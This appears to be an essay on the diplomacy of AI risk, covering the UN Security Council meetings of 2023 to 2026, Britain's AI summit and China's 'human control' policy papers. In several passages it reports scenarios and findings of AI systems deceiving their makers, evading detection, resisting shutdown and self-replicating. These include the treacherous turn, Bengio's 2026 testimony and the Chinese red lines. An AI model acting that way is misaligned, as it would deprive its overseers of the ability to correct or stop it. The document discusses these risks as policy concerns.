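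The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still works on the problem. In a January 2026 debate (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026), Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quoted its warning of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced" systems. He also quoted the head of MI5, who had spoken of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight.

### Who was in charge

Sunak's office led preparations for the summit, and the technology department supplied most of the staff. Sunak appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, as his personal representatives.

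The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July, and British diplomats helped with invitations and talks with other capitals. These are ordinary tasks for a foreign ministry when a prime minister has decided to hold a summit. Even at the General Assembly that September, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, spoke rather than Cleverly. He told delegates that the summit would aim to pre-empt the risks of frontier AI, according to UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*. Four years earlier, Johnson had asked the same assembly for principles covering every new technology, from smart meters to gene editing.

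The arrangement allowed fast decisions, but it made British policy depend heavily on one politician's interest and left diplomats little time to learn the subject before they had to explain it abroad.

### The critics

Some critics thought the companies had too much influence. The heads of three laboratories had discussed existential threats with Sunak two weeks before he announced the summit, and the laboratories then offered voluntary access to their models. Shortly before the summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, wrote to Sunak that big technology companies dominated the event and that it was closed to most of the people already affected by AI. They also complained about priorities. A government that worries about extinction may neglect workers dismissed by an algorithm, and companies may prefer to discuss distant dangers because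 those cost them less today.

The charge that the companies influenced the government is plausible but hard to prove from the sequence of events. The government first printed the researchers' argument in 2014 and wrote its sentence about AGI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before Sunak took office. The companies did not introduce the idea to Whitehall, though their visit may well have made it urgent.

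In a speech that October, Sunak answered that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", and that the government therefore needed its own experts to test the models. Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models. But Sunak also said he would not rush to regulate, so the experts had no legal power to demand a model or stop its release.

Others saw Britain's bid to lead on AI as a search for status after Brexit. The European Union was negotiating an AI law that Britain no longer had any part in writing. At the end of May 2023, American and European officials discussed a voluntary code for AI companies in a council that Britain did not belong to. Yasmin Afina of the think tank Chatham House told the BBC in June that Britain would struggle to reconcile the American and European approaches and should not be too ambitious. When reporters asked Sunak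 why a medium-sized country should lead, he replied that hardly any Western country except the United States had more expertise in AI.

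## The Security Council meeting of July 2023

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council, which has the main responsibility for international peace and security, held its first formal meeting on AI. All fifteen members spoke, including the five permanent members, which can veto decisions (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), and the ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Readers can therefore use the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), to compare what fifteen governments chose to mention about AI on the same morning.

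Three delegates mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. The British and American delegates did not mention it, although the heads of three leading AI companies in their countries had signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI seven weeks earlier.

### Why Britain called it

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, and the president can choose a theme for a few special meetings. Britain held the presidency in July 2023, just after Sunak had announced his summit on AI safety. The *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, linked the meeting to a broader British campaign to draw attention to the rapid development of AI. Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, told the news site PassBlue that he wanted a serious discussion of opportunities and risks, and of how inclusive international cooperation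 could make AI safe (*The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*, 2023). The meeting was also easy to hold because nobody expected the Council to adopt anything at the end.

Security Council Report noted on the eve of the meeting that Council members had already discussed related subjects, namely cybersecurity and technology for peacekeeping in 2021, and technology and security in 2022. In May 2021 China, with Kenya and Mexico, had also organised an informal meeting on emerging technologies.

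Britain's ambassador to the UN circulated a concept note to help delegations prepare (Woodward, 2023, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*). British officials wrote in it that many leading experts had warned that more general AI technologies, "as yet undeveloped", could endanger humanity. They then listed what they called AI frontier risks, all of them forms of misuse: cyberattacks, disinformation, threats to biosecurity and the design of weapons of mass destruction. The note ended with questions about promoting responsible AI, using AI in the UN's own work and preventing AI from making conflicts worse. A delegation that wrote its speech by answering these questions would have had little reason to consider the risk of people losing control of AI.

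In early July, Britain expected two outside briefers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the Chinese technology investor Kai-Fu Lee. By the middle of the month it had replaced them with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Each pair included someone who had signed the public statement on extinction, first Hassabis and then Zeng.

### Three briefings

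António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke first. He spent much of his speech on harm that people could do with AI, such as terrorism, cyberattacks and disinformation, and also mentioned malfunctioning systems. He mentioned existential risk in one sentence, telling the Council that AI's "creators themselves have warned" of much bigger, potentially catastrophic and existential risks ahead (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). He added that governments that failed to address those risks would be derelict in their duty to present and future generations.

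Guterres passed on the warning without endorsing it, much as a UNICRI official had done in 2016 by putting a question mark after "An Existential Risk". He therefore did not have to defend the argument, but his speech was misleading about where it came from. Bostrom and Russell had made it years before anyone built a generative AI product. A delegate who knew only this speech could have thought the idea of existential risk came from AI companies, as some critics of Sunak's summit already suspected.

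Guterres also said AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already in public hands, the software could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field. He welcomed calls for a UN agency and announced an advisory board. The bodies he suggested as examples for the agency had very different powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change only assesses research. He therefore left open whether anybody would have the right to inspect a company's models, which is the question that matters most for loss of control. In 2024 states agreed on a scientific panel and a regular dialogue instead of an agency.

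Clark began by saying that only companies had the computers, data and money to build the most capable systems, and that governments could not leave the work to them alone. He saw two dangers. The first was misuse, since a system that helps people understand biology might also help them make biological weapons. The second was that nobody understood these systems well enough to predict what they would do. He compared developers to people who build engines "without understanding the science of combustion", and warned that subtle problems missed during development might appear after a system's release.

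He called for testing of frontier systems. There were no standards for it, he said, so companies knew far more than the governments trying to regulate them. He argued, a few minutes after Guterres had proposed a new agency, that regulation would fail if it started with "grand policy ideas" that were not backed by measurements.

Clark did not mention extinction, although Anthropic's chief executive had signed the statement in May. His point about unpredictability came closest to the original warning, but he described the problem as hidden flaws, which better tests can find, and did not mention the treacherous turn. His advice was still the most practical that the Council received that day, and Britain took a similar approach when it set up its AI Safety Institute in November.

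Zeng, who said he was giving his personal view, went much further and told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. On the long-term risk, he argued that people had "not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it should protect humankind" and that finding a solution might take decades. This is close to Bostrom's argument about intelligence and goals.

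Zeng's argument about the near term was less clear. He described existing AI systems as information-processing tools with no real understanding, but argued that AI might still kill everybody by exploiting human weaknesses, without even knowing what death meant. He also warned against using AI in negotiations between countries, because it could amplify deception and distrust until they led to catastrophe. He seems to have had in mind a disaster that people bring about themselves, possibly with nuclear weapons, after AI has misled them. That is a serious possibility, but it differs from the risk of a system that resists being switched off.

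Zeng asked the Council to set up an expert working group on near-term and long-term challenges. No delegate supported the idea in the meeting or repeated the word "extinction". But the dated record shows that all fifteen governments heard the warning from a scientist whom Britain had invited.

### What the fifteen members said

The table sorts the members by what their own delegates said, whatever the briefers had told them. It uses the following rule:

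- A member **named loss of control** if its delegate described a danger that AI in general might act against human intentions or beyond people's ability to control it. Warnings about autonomous weapons alone do not count, and neither do general calls for human control.
- A member **doubted the premise** if its delegate disputed that there was a real link between AI and threats to international peace and security.
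- Every other member named **only other dangers**.

| Member | Class | What the delegate said |
|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | Named loss of control | AI may be advancing too fast for people to control it safely |
| China | Named loss of control | AI must not run away from people, who must be able to pause it |
| Ecuador | Named loss of control | Researchers do not know how to ensure that AI serves people and does not destroy them |
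| Albania | Only other dangers | Disinformation, cyberweapons, biological weapons, bias |
| Brazil | Only other dangers | Bias and errors, autonomous weapons, new chemical agents and pathogens, AI linked to nuclear weapons |
| Britain | Only other dangers | Disinformation, weapons of mass destruction, strategic instability |
| France | Only other dangers | Disinformation, cyberattacks, changes in warfare |
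| Gabon | Only other dangers | Terrorism, crime, cyberattacks, disinformation |
| Ghana | Only other dangers | Autonomous weapons, disinformation, terrorists' use of drones |
| Japan | Only other dangers | Use by oppressive rulers and terrorists, disinformation |
| Malta | Only other dangers | Cyberattacks, disinformation, autonomous weapons, discrimination |
| Switzerland | Only other dangers | Disinformation, cyberoperations, stereotypes in data |
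| United Arab Emirates | Only other dangers | Hatred and disinformation, attacks on infrastructure, bias |
| United States | Only other dangers | Disinformation, bias, cyberattacks, censorship and repression |
| Russia | Doubted the premise | The link to peace and security is "somewhat artificial" |

Three of the fifteen members named loss of control as a danger, eleven named only other dangers, and one doubted the premise. Thirteen delegates, all except those of Brazil and Ecuador, raised false or misleading information, which was by far the most common subject.

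### Mozambique, China and Ecuador

Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Gonçalves, opened by assuring the Council that only humans had written his speech. He said that rapid progress had raised concern that AI might no longer be safely controllable, and he called this caution warranted. He added that some models already had capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control. He cited the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the story of a boy who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. The comparison is apt because the broom causes harm by carrying out its task, without any intent to harm. Gonçalves also described AI models as machines that improve themselves in a continuous loop, which greatly overstated what they could do in 2023.

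Mozambique's delegate was the only one to say that states would need to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor the use of AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. He did not explain what would count as credible or who would judge it. The evidence would also come too late in a treacherous turn, where an AI cooperates until it is powerful enough to act against people. But the proposal had some value for diplomats, because it turned a vague fear into a question that a scientific panel could examine. Other states could also have held Mozambique to it.

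China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted ethical rules to prevent AI from "running away from us like a wild horse". He said states should ensure that risks beyond human control did not occur and that humanity could "press the pause button at critical moments". He also said companies should avoid developing technologies that might have serious consequences. China had already sent the UN two papers on AI, but the press picked up on the horse comparison. Reuters put it in the first sentence of its report, which the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong published under the headline *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*.

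A pause button is close to what Bostrom's institute called interruptibility when it wrote to the White House in 2016. Zhang did not discuss whether a very capable system might prevent people from pausing it. Much of the rest of his speech was about fairness to developing countries, and he accused certain developed countries of obstructing the technological progress of others in pursuit of hegemony. His remarks on control therefore came with a complaint about American policy that Washington was bound to reject.

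Ecuador's delegate, Pérez Loose, was the only one to use the researchers' own term. He told the Council that they spoke of a problem of alignment, which he described as ensuring that AI's discoveries would "serve us rather than destroy us". He compared it to a question that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had faced. The comparison makes his argument less clear, since a nuclear weapon destroys people only when somebody decides to use it. Similarly, he could have meant that people would use AI's "discoveries" to destroy. Ecuador is therefore the weakest of the three cases.

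Two other delegates came close to naming loss of control. Hoxha, of Albania, mentioned that "some, more alarmist" people had warned of risks to civilisation. He thought it right to ask serious questions about systems that even their designers did not fully understand, but he was more worried about people who intend to cause harm. Japan's minister of state, Takei, asked whether humanity had the self-discipline to control AI, and answered that human beings could and should control it. Between two and five members named loss of control, depending on how strictly the rule is read.

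### Familiar quarrels

The permanent members mostly described AI as a danger that came from their rivals. The American delegate, DeLaurentis, said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", clearly referring to authoritarian governments. France's ambassador, De Rivière, thought information warfare was the greatest danger, and cited campaigns in Mali and the Central African Republic and those accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine. China's ambassador, Zhang, criticised the clubs of rich countries. Russia's delegate, Polyanskiy, accused American intelligence services of manipulating technology companies.

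Loss of control is of little use in such arguments, because no state would lose control on purpose. It is also the danger the permanent members had most reason to agree on, since a system that escaped from an American laboratory would threaten China and Russia as much as the United States.

Britain had invited the briefers, and Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired the meeting. In his speech he named disinformation, weapons of mass destruction and the effect of AI on deterrence, and he twice described the gains from AI as momentous or immense. He mentioned "the risks to humanity" only in passing, when he said that AI companies would have to work with governments. Two years earlier, other British ministers had written plainly about AGI with the wrong goals. The Foreign Office had played little part in that work, which may explain why Cleverly's speech resembled an ordinary statement on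 new technology.

### Whether the Council was the right place

Brazil's delegate, França Danese, began by reading out a paragraph, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He used this to argue for humility, since even the best researchers could not yet assess the full scale of the challenge. He warned the Council not to "overly securitize" AI by concentrating the discussion there. Companies had developed AI mainly for civilian use, he said, so it was premature to see it primarily as a matter of peace and security. He preferred to hold the discussion in the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Ghana's delegate likewise thought that rules for AI should not be left to the Security Council alone.

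Brazil was applying the scholars' concept of securitization, and it had good reasons for raising it. Once the Council treats something as a security threat, the five states with vetoes gain the most influence over it, and they include the states most likely to compete over AI. França Danese still wanted a very stern warning about AI combined with weapons of mass destruction, so Brazil appears in the table among the members that named other dangers.

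Polyanskiy objected more fundamentally that the British concept note gave no concrete arguments for a link between AI and international peace and security, "at least not yet". He argued that the note only listed technological trends and that experts would probably need years to work out the risks. He had asked an AI system for its opinion, and it had replied that AI could pose certain threats, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He took this reply as support for his view, although it supported the British note at least as well.

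Polyanskiy was right that the note gave few reasons. It included a claim that experts were worried but no explanation of why, so delegations could not judge whether the worry was sound. But he did not discuss Zeng's argument. He held that the threat lay with unscrupulous users of AI in the West and "not with AI itself", which rules out loss of control from the start.

Russia also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. This opposition may matter more than its doubts about the agenda. If AI systems could escape control, a state would want to know whether its rivals were training them safely, which would be hard to find out without some kind of international inspection.

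### Rich and poor members

None of the seven rich members (Britain, France, Japan, Malta, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States) named loss of control, while three of the eight others did. Chance could easily produce this pattern. If three of the fifteen members were picked at random, all three would come from the eight poorer members about one time in eight (56 of 455 combinations).

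Among the three members with the strongest AI companies, China named the danger, but Britain and the United States did not. Having an AI industry therefore did not determine what a delegate said, though it may have affected what a delegate was willing to propose. Mozambique had no leading AI company that a treaty would restrain, so it gave up nothing by making its offer. Ghana and Gabon had none either, but their delegates talked about terrorists, drones and peacekeeping, subjects with which their governments had experience.

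The table is weak evidence of how seriously a government took the warning, because diplomats wrote the speeches while officials in other departments did the policy work in London and Washington. Within four months of the meeting, Britain had acted on loss of control through the AI Safety Institute, and the United States had done so through Biden's executive order. Neither Mozambique nor Ecuador did anything comparable.

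The speeches were also short, with eighteen people speaking in little more than two hours, so a delegate who left something out may have run out of time. Six delegates spoke wholly or mainly in languages other than English, so the classification partly depends on translators. For example, the UN's translators wrote "wild horse" where Reuters wrote "runaway horse", and only the second clearly describes an animal that has escaped its rider.

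### The Council returns to AI, 2024 to 2026

The Council next met on AI on 19 December 2024, during the US presidency, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2015, was one of the briefers. According to the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he said there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. But he also said that AI would certainly surpass human intellectual abilities, probably within a decade or two. He expected these superintelligent systems to "do our bidding and remain under our control", because guardrails would shape their behaviour as laws shape people's.

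LeCun thus accepted the first step of Bostrom's argument but rejected its conclusion. He did not tell the Council how engineers would build the guardrails or check that they held. His comparison with laws is not entirely reassuring, since people break laws. His employer, Meta, also had an interest in the answer because it published its models openly, and he asked governments not to hinder that practice.

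The other briefer, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, described bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems, and proposed an international research institute. Neither she nor Guterres warned of extinction, so the Council heard one leading scientist deny existential risk, and the other did not respond.

Under the rule used for 2023, only South Korea's delegate, Hwang, clearly named loss of control. He said that future threats could come not only from people abusing AI "but also from AI being out of human control". No other delegate in either meeting distinguished the two dangers as clearly. Russia's ambassador came close to naming loss of control when he said that nobody must allow AI to dominate human beings, though he repeated that the Council was the wrong place to discuss the subject.

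The three members that had named the danger in 2023 were all still on the Council, but none of them clearly did so again. Mozambique's foreign minister did not repeat the offer of a treaty. Zhang's successor as China's ambassador wanted AI kept under control but advised against letting fear paralyse progress. Slovenia's delegate, citing Guterres, called AI an existential threat, and gave examples ranging from cyberoperations to the reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza. Guterres had taken the phrase from scientists, but the delegate did not repeat their argument about control.

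Blinken spoke about hackers, surveillance and malfunctioning weapons. Two months earlier, President Biden had ordered tests of whether AI models might behave maliciously on their own. Kariuki, speaking for Britain, focused on the opportunities AI offers.

South Korea took up the subject when it next held the presidency. President Lee Jae Myung was due to chair an open debate on 24 September 2025, with Bengio among the briefers, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The UN's press summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, reports speakers' warnings that misuse or weaponisation of AI, especially by armed forces, could pose an existential threat to humanity. The Council had come to accept the word "existential", but this summary used it to describe what people might do with AI.

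The Council's work produced few agreed texts in these years. In October 2024 members adopted a statement that promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically but did not single out AI as a danger. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) called the Council's engagement with new technology "limited, fragmented, and politically contested" and blamed this mainly on divisions among the permanent members. It recommended an informal expert group on technology, much like the working group Zeng had asked for in 2023.

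The Security Council first discussed loss of control at length on 23 September 2026, at a high-level meeting that France called during its presidency. Bengio told members that some systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He named loss of control as one of three major threats, along with catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reported that he also called for governments to license frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could align and monitor them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI might advance beyond its developers' ability to control it, a danger that his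 co-founder had not mentioned at the July 2023 meeting.

Some governments had also changed their language. France's delegate had concentrated on disinformation in 2023. Its foreign minister now said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026, in Chinese). Russia's deputy ambassador now put human control of AI first among the ways to reduce risk, though he insisted that each state should decide on its own controls. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told the meeting that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The American delegation rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

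In *Aware but Unwired*, published that autumn by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, researchers found that the Council still had no regular access to technical experts on AI and that its permanent members were too divided to create a special body. They saw more promise in the Council's debates, because states that keep repeating a concept such as "meaningful human control" may gradually turn it into international law. As the phrase is used in Geneva, though, such a rule would cover only the use of force.

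Guterres returned to both subjects at another open debate on 24 November 2026. He asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods of verifying its risks and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The first specific danger to peace and security he raised was AI that selects targets in war.

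## China's foreign ministry and the talks with Washington

Chinese diplomats first wrote that machines must stay "under human control" in December 2021, in a paper about weapons, and soon extended the phrase to all AI. The phrase was still new to the foreign ministry when Zhang Jun drew on it in July 2023, telling the Security Council that AI must not run away like a wild horse. Unlike Chinese scientists and standards officials, the diplomats did not describe a machine that might resist control.

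### Control as public order

China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national plan for AI on 20 July 2017. The council wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The planners promised to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), and listed the dangers as lost jobs, invasions of privacy, and disruption to law, government and international relations.

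The plan also describes AI as a means of control. AI would detect changes in what groups of people think and feel, and so play "an irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". Control in this plan therefore means the state's hold over an industry and over society.

The planners wrote that China would study "major international common problems such as robot alienation". The Chinese word for alienation, *yihua*, is also the Marxist term for what happens when things people make come to dominate them. The planners may have meant machines that turn on their makers, but they did not explain the phrase. They gave the science ministry the job of carrying out the plan.

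### Two sources of one phrase

China's diplomats took up the subject in May 2021, when China presided over the Security Council and organised an informal meeting on emerging technologies. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021), their concept note warned about the military use of such technologies, especially by terrorists. CGTN's *China proposes solutions to develop and govern emerging technologies* (2021) lists five proposals by Zhang Jun, China's UN ambassador, none of which was about keeping AI under control. He wanted states to pay special attention to armed conflict, keep the technologies away from terrorists and avoid "blockades and barriers to technology".

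China usually tries to keep broad themes off the UN Security Council's agenda. In *The UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies*, Roberts interpreted its choice of emerging technologies as a sign that it wants states, rather than companies or campaigners, to write the rules. She also reported that the participants worried most about new weapons, because an arms race might lead armies to deploy them too early.

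The phrase about human control appeared twice later that year. In September a committee of experts that advises the science ministry issued ethical norms for AI. CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, lists "the assurance of controllability and trustworthiness" as one of six basic requirements. Under it, people may stop an AI system at any time, and AI must always remain under human control. The norms were for use inside China and covered ordinary products, protecting a person who wants to stop dealing with a machine.

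In December the foreign ministry used similar words about weapons. "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control", it wrote in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), and people should be able to suspend them at any time. The ministry feared "serious harms or even disasters", but only from military uses of AI. It submitted the paper to the Geneva weapons talks and used "control" in the sense used there.

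### From weapons to all AI

The ministry joined the two lines in a November 2022 paper on the ethics of AI. It also submitted the paper to the weapons forum, according to *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2022). That was an odd place for a text that deals mostly with data protection, bias and the training of users. The likely reason is how the ministry is organised, which led China's diplomats to learn about AI largely as a problem of arms control. The ministry's web page *Artificial Intelligence Issues* belongs to the Department of Arms Control, which files the ethics paper there alongside later documents on trade and development.

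The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) calls on governments to make developers "ensure that AI is always under the control of humans". This wording is close to that of the domestic norms, and the preceding clause, against the "premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences", comes almost word for word from the weapons paper.

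Here "control" covers AI in general for the first time in these diplomatic papers. The term could include control of a runaway system, but the officials did not mention one. They advised governments to "bear in mind worst-case scenarios" without giving an example, so the phrase could refer to human extinction or to a leaked database.

The ministry did not yet use the phrase consistently. In February 2023 it issued *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, which lists twenty priorities for cooperation under Xi Jinping's initiative. AI comes fifteenth, together with other emerging technologies. The point on AI offers to "prevent and manage potential security risks" and refers to the two earlier papers, but does not mention human control.

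Zhang's speech to the Security Council in July drew on both papers. His "pause button" resembles the 2021 demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, and his warning about technologies with serious consequences repeats the clause on premature use. He was the first of these officials to use the image of a runaway machine.

Xi endorsed the phrase three months later, on 18 October 2023, when he announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for the countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Zhang had the initiative circulated at the UN with his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls on developers to "ensure that AI always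 remains under human control" and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace.

This again refers to control over AI in general, and the only reason given is that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". Officials were much more specific about domestic order, opposing the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order".

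Over the three papers, the demands that accompanied human control changed.

| Demand | Military AI, 2021 | AI ethics, 2022 | Governance initiative, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a system | People can suspend weapons at any time | None | None |
| Premature use | Armies should avoid it | Developers should avoid it | None |
| Access to technology | Remove "man-made barriers" | No "exclusive groups" or malicious obstruction | No "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain |

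As the phrase spread from weapons to all AI, it no longer required the ability to stop the machine, which had given it practical force. The complaint about access became more pointed.

### Scientists who described the danger

Chinese researchers wrote about runaway AI systems before the diplomats did. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. In 2020 Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, wrote that AI systems might come to defend their "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. Russell and his colleagues similarly argue that a system with a task has a reason to avoid being switched off. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe.

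Wasil and Durgin searched only for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common the view was. They wrote that an influential minority of Chinese scholars were concerned about existential risk.

Fu Ying gave such ideas a path to the foreign ministry. She had been a vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, and after leaving office she led a centre on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing. From 2019 the centre ran a private dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Washington on AI and national security, mainly military AI. Her counterpart was John Allen, a retired American general. Such talks between people outside government let each side test ideas that its officials cannot yet discuss, and a former vice minister knows which officials to tell afterwards. How much she passed on is not public.

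The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, directly addressed loss of control over AI. Bengio and Russell met leading Chinese computer scientists there, including Andrew Yao, the country's best known. In their first statement, the participants asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also proposed red lines for AI. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy of it.

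The group met again in Beijing in March 2024, and Fu took part. The second statement, as Wasil and Durgin quote it, warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It attributed these to "misuse and loss of control", two dangers that the foreign ministry's papers had never distinguished. The scientists drew five red lines. An AI system should not:

- copy or improve itself without human approval
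- seek power
- help people build weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks
- deceive its makers about what it can do

The first, second and last of these are about loss of control.

Some participants also advised the government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the committee that had written the 2021 ethical norms. Yi Zeng, also a member, publicly supported the ministry's ethics paper in *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (2022), eight months before he warned the Security Council of human extinction. Chinese officials had therefore heard the argument from people they trusted, and the ministry did not depend on foreign institutes for it.

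### Two kinds of control in one standard

The clearest official response came from the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. In its security requirements for generative AI, issued in early 2024, the committee told companies to treat with caution any model with the "ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". A government worried only about misuse would have little reason to include self-replication. The scientists' second statement cannot have prompted the clause, because the requirements came out shortly before they met in Beijing.

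Most of the standard, however, is about speech. Companies must screen for material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and must suspend service to any user who enters forbidden text three times in a row or five times in a day. The clause on self-replication has no such thresholds and contains only a call for attention and caution.

In September 2024 the same committee published a framework for AI safety and presented it as a way of carrying out Xi's initiative. It listed the risk that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from humans. China had thus named loss of control and, with the clause on self-replication, had taken a weak form of action. No foreign ministry paper had described the danger so plainly. In Britain in 2021, too, diplomats' texts had been vaguer than those of officials who worked on technology.

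### The talks in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to open government talks on AI. China had signed the declaration of the AI summit at Bletchley Park two weeks earlier. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans sent Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department.

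The two governments exchanged views on how to manage the risks of AI, and both called the meeting constructive. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint text and set no date for a second round.

Loss of control over AI threatens both countries, so it should have suited the talks. But it was hypothetical, while the accusations about misuse and chips were urgent, and a delegation has to return with something its own government asked for.

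### Humans decide on nuclear weapons

The two presidents agreed on more specific wording when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese account used nearly the same words. According to both accounts, the presidents also said that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

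American officials had wanted China to commit to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons for years before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle in Lima in November 2024. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed seeking such a commitment in 2021, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the promise that the United States, Britain and France had made. China had been hard to persuade. Two months before the Lima meeting, it declined to endorse the document on military AI that other states approved at a summit in Seoul.

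The understanding covers only the last step of a nuclear decision. Before a president decides, sensors detect what may be a missile, software classifies the signal as real or false, and officers use the result to advise the president, all within minutes. An AI system that misread the signal could lead a human to launch, and the decision would still formally be a human one. Zeng had warned the Security Council about this kind of disaster, in which people kill because AI has misled them. The text also provides no way to check whether either side is complying.

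The understanding still has some use, because it rules out a machine that retaliates by itself and gives later negotiators agreed words to build on. It was easy to agree to, since hardly any leader wants to hand that power to software. "Human control" has the same meaning here as in Geneva. The two accounts also contained a general promise to address the risks of AI and improve its safety, but neither mentioned systems that people might be unable to stop, so the understanding was not an agreed text on loss of control.

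### Concern or advantage?

Sceptics can read China's language as a bid for leadership and an argument against American export limits. China always paired its demand for control with a demand for access. Zhang opposed technological blockades in May 2021, before he spoke of control. The ethics paper appeared less than six weeks after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Xi launched his initiative the day after Washington tightened those limits. His audience was developing countries, which share the complaint about access. In 2024 China sponsored a UN resolution on helping such countries build up their AI.

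The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because officials must have drafted Xi's initiative well before the forum, and the complaint about barriers is older than the chip rules. The initiative's content is stronger evidence. It urges countries to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". The Chinese and Western scientists wanted governments to be able to shut down a dangerous system "including all copies", which is impossible once a company has published a model, because anyone can copy it and nobody can recall the copies. Open publication has benefits, since outsiders can examine the models and small countries can use them. But a ministry that mainly feared a runaway system would have had to discuss the conflict between open publication and shutdown, and the initiative does not mention it.

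The case that China's concern is real rests on its domestic policy. It told its own companies to watch for self-replicating models, which neither improves its standing abroad nor helps to loosen chip controls. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership also called for a system to oversee AI safety. The party has its own reason to worry, since a state that penalizes subversive chatbot answers does not want AI that nobody can control. This motive is different from Bostrom's, but it can lead to some of the same precautions.

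The two readings fit different parts of the government. The foreign ministry's papers mostly argue for access and influence, with control added as a respectable principle. The standards committee and the scientists who advise the state show more interest in the danger itself. A commitment that required China to give something up, such as letting foreign experts inspect its laboratories or withholding a capable model from publication, would be better evidence than any of these texts. None of the papers commits China to either.

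### The hotline of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a narrower proposal to Chinese officials in New York, under which the two governments would alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

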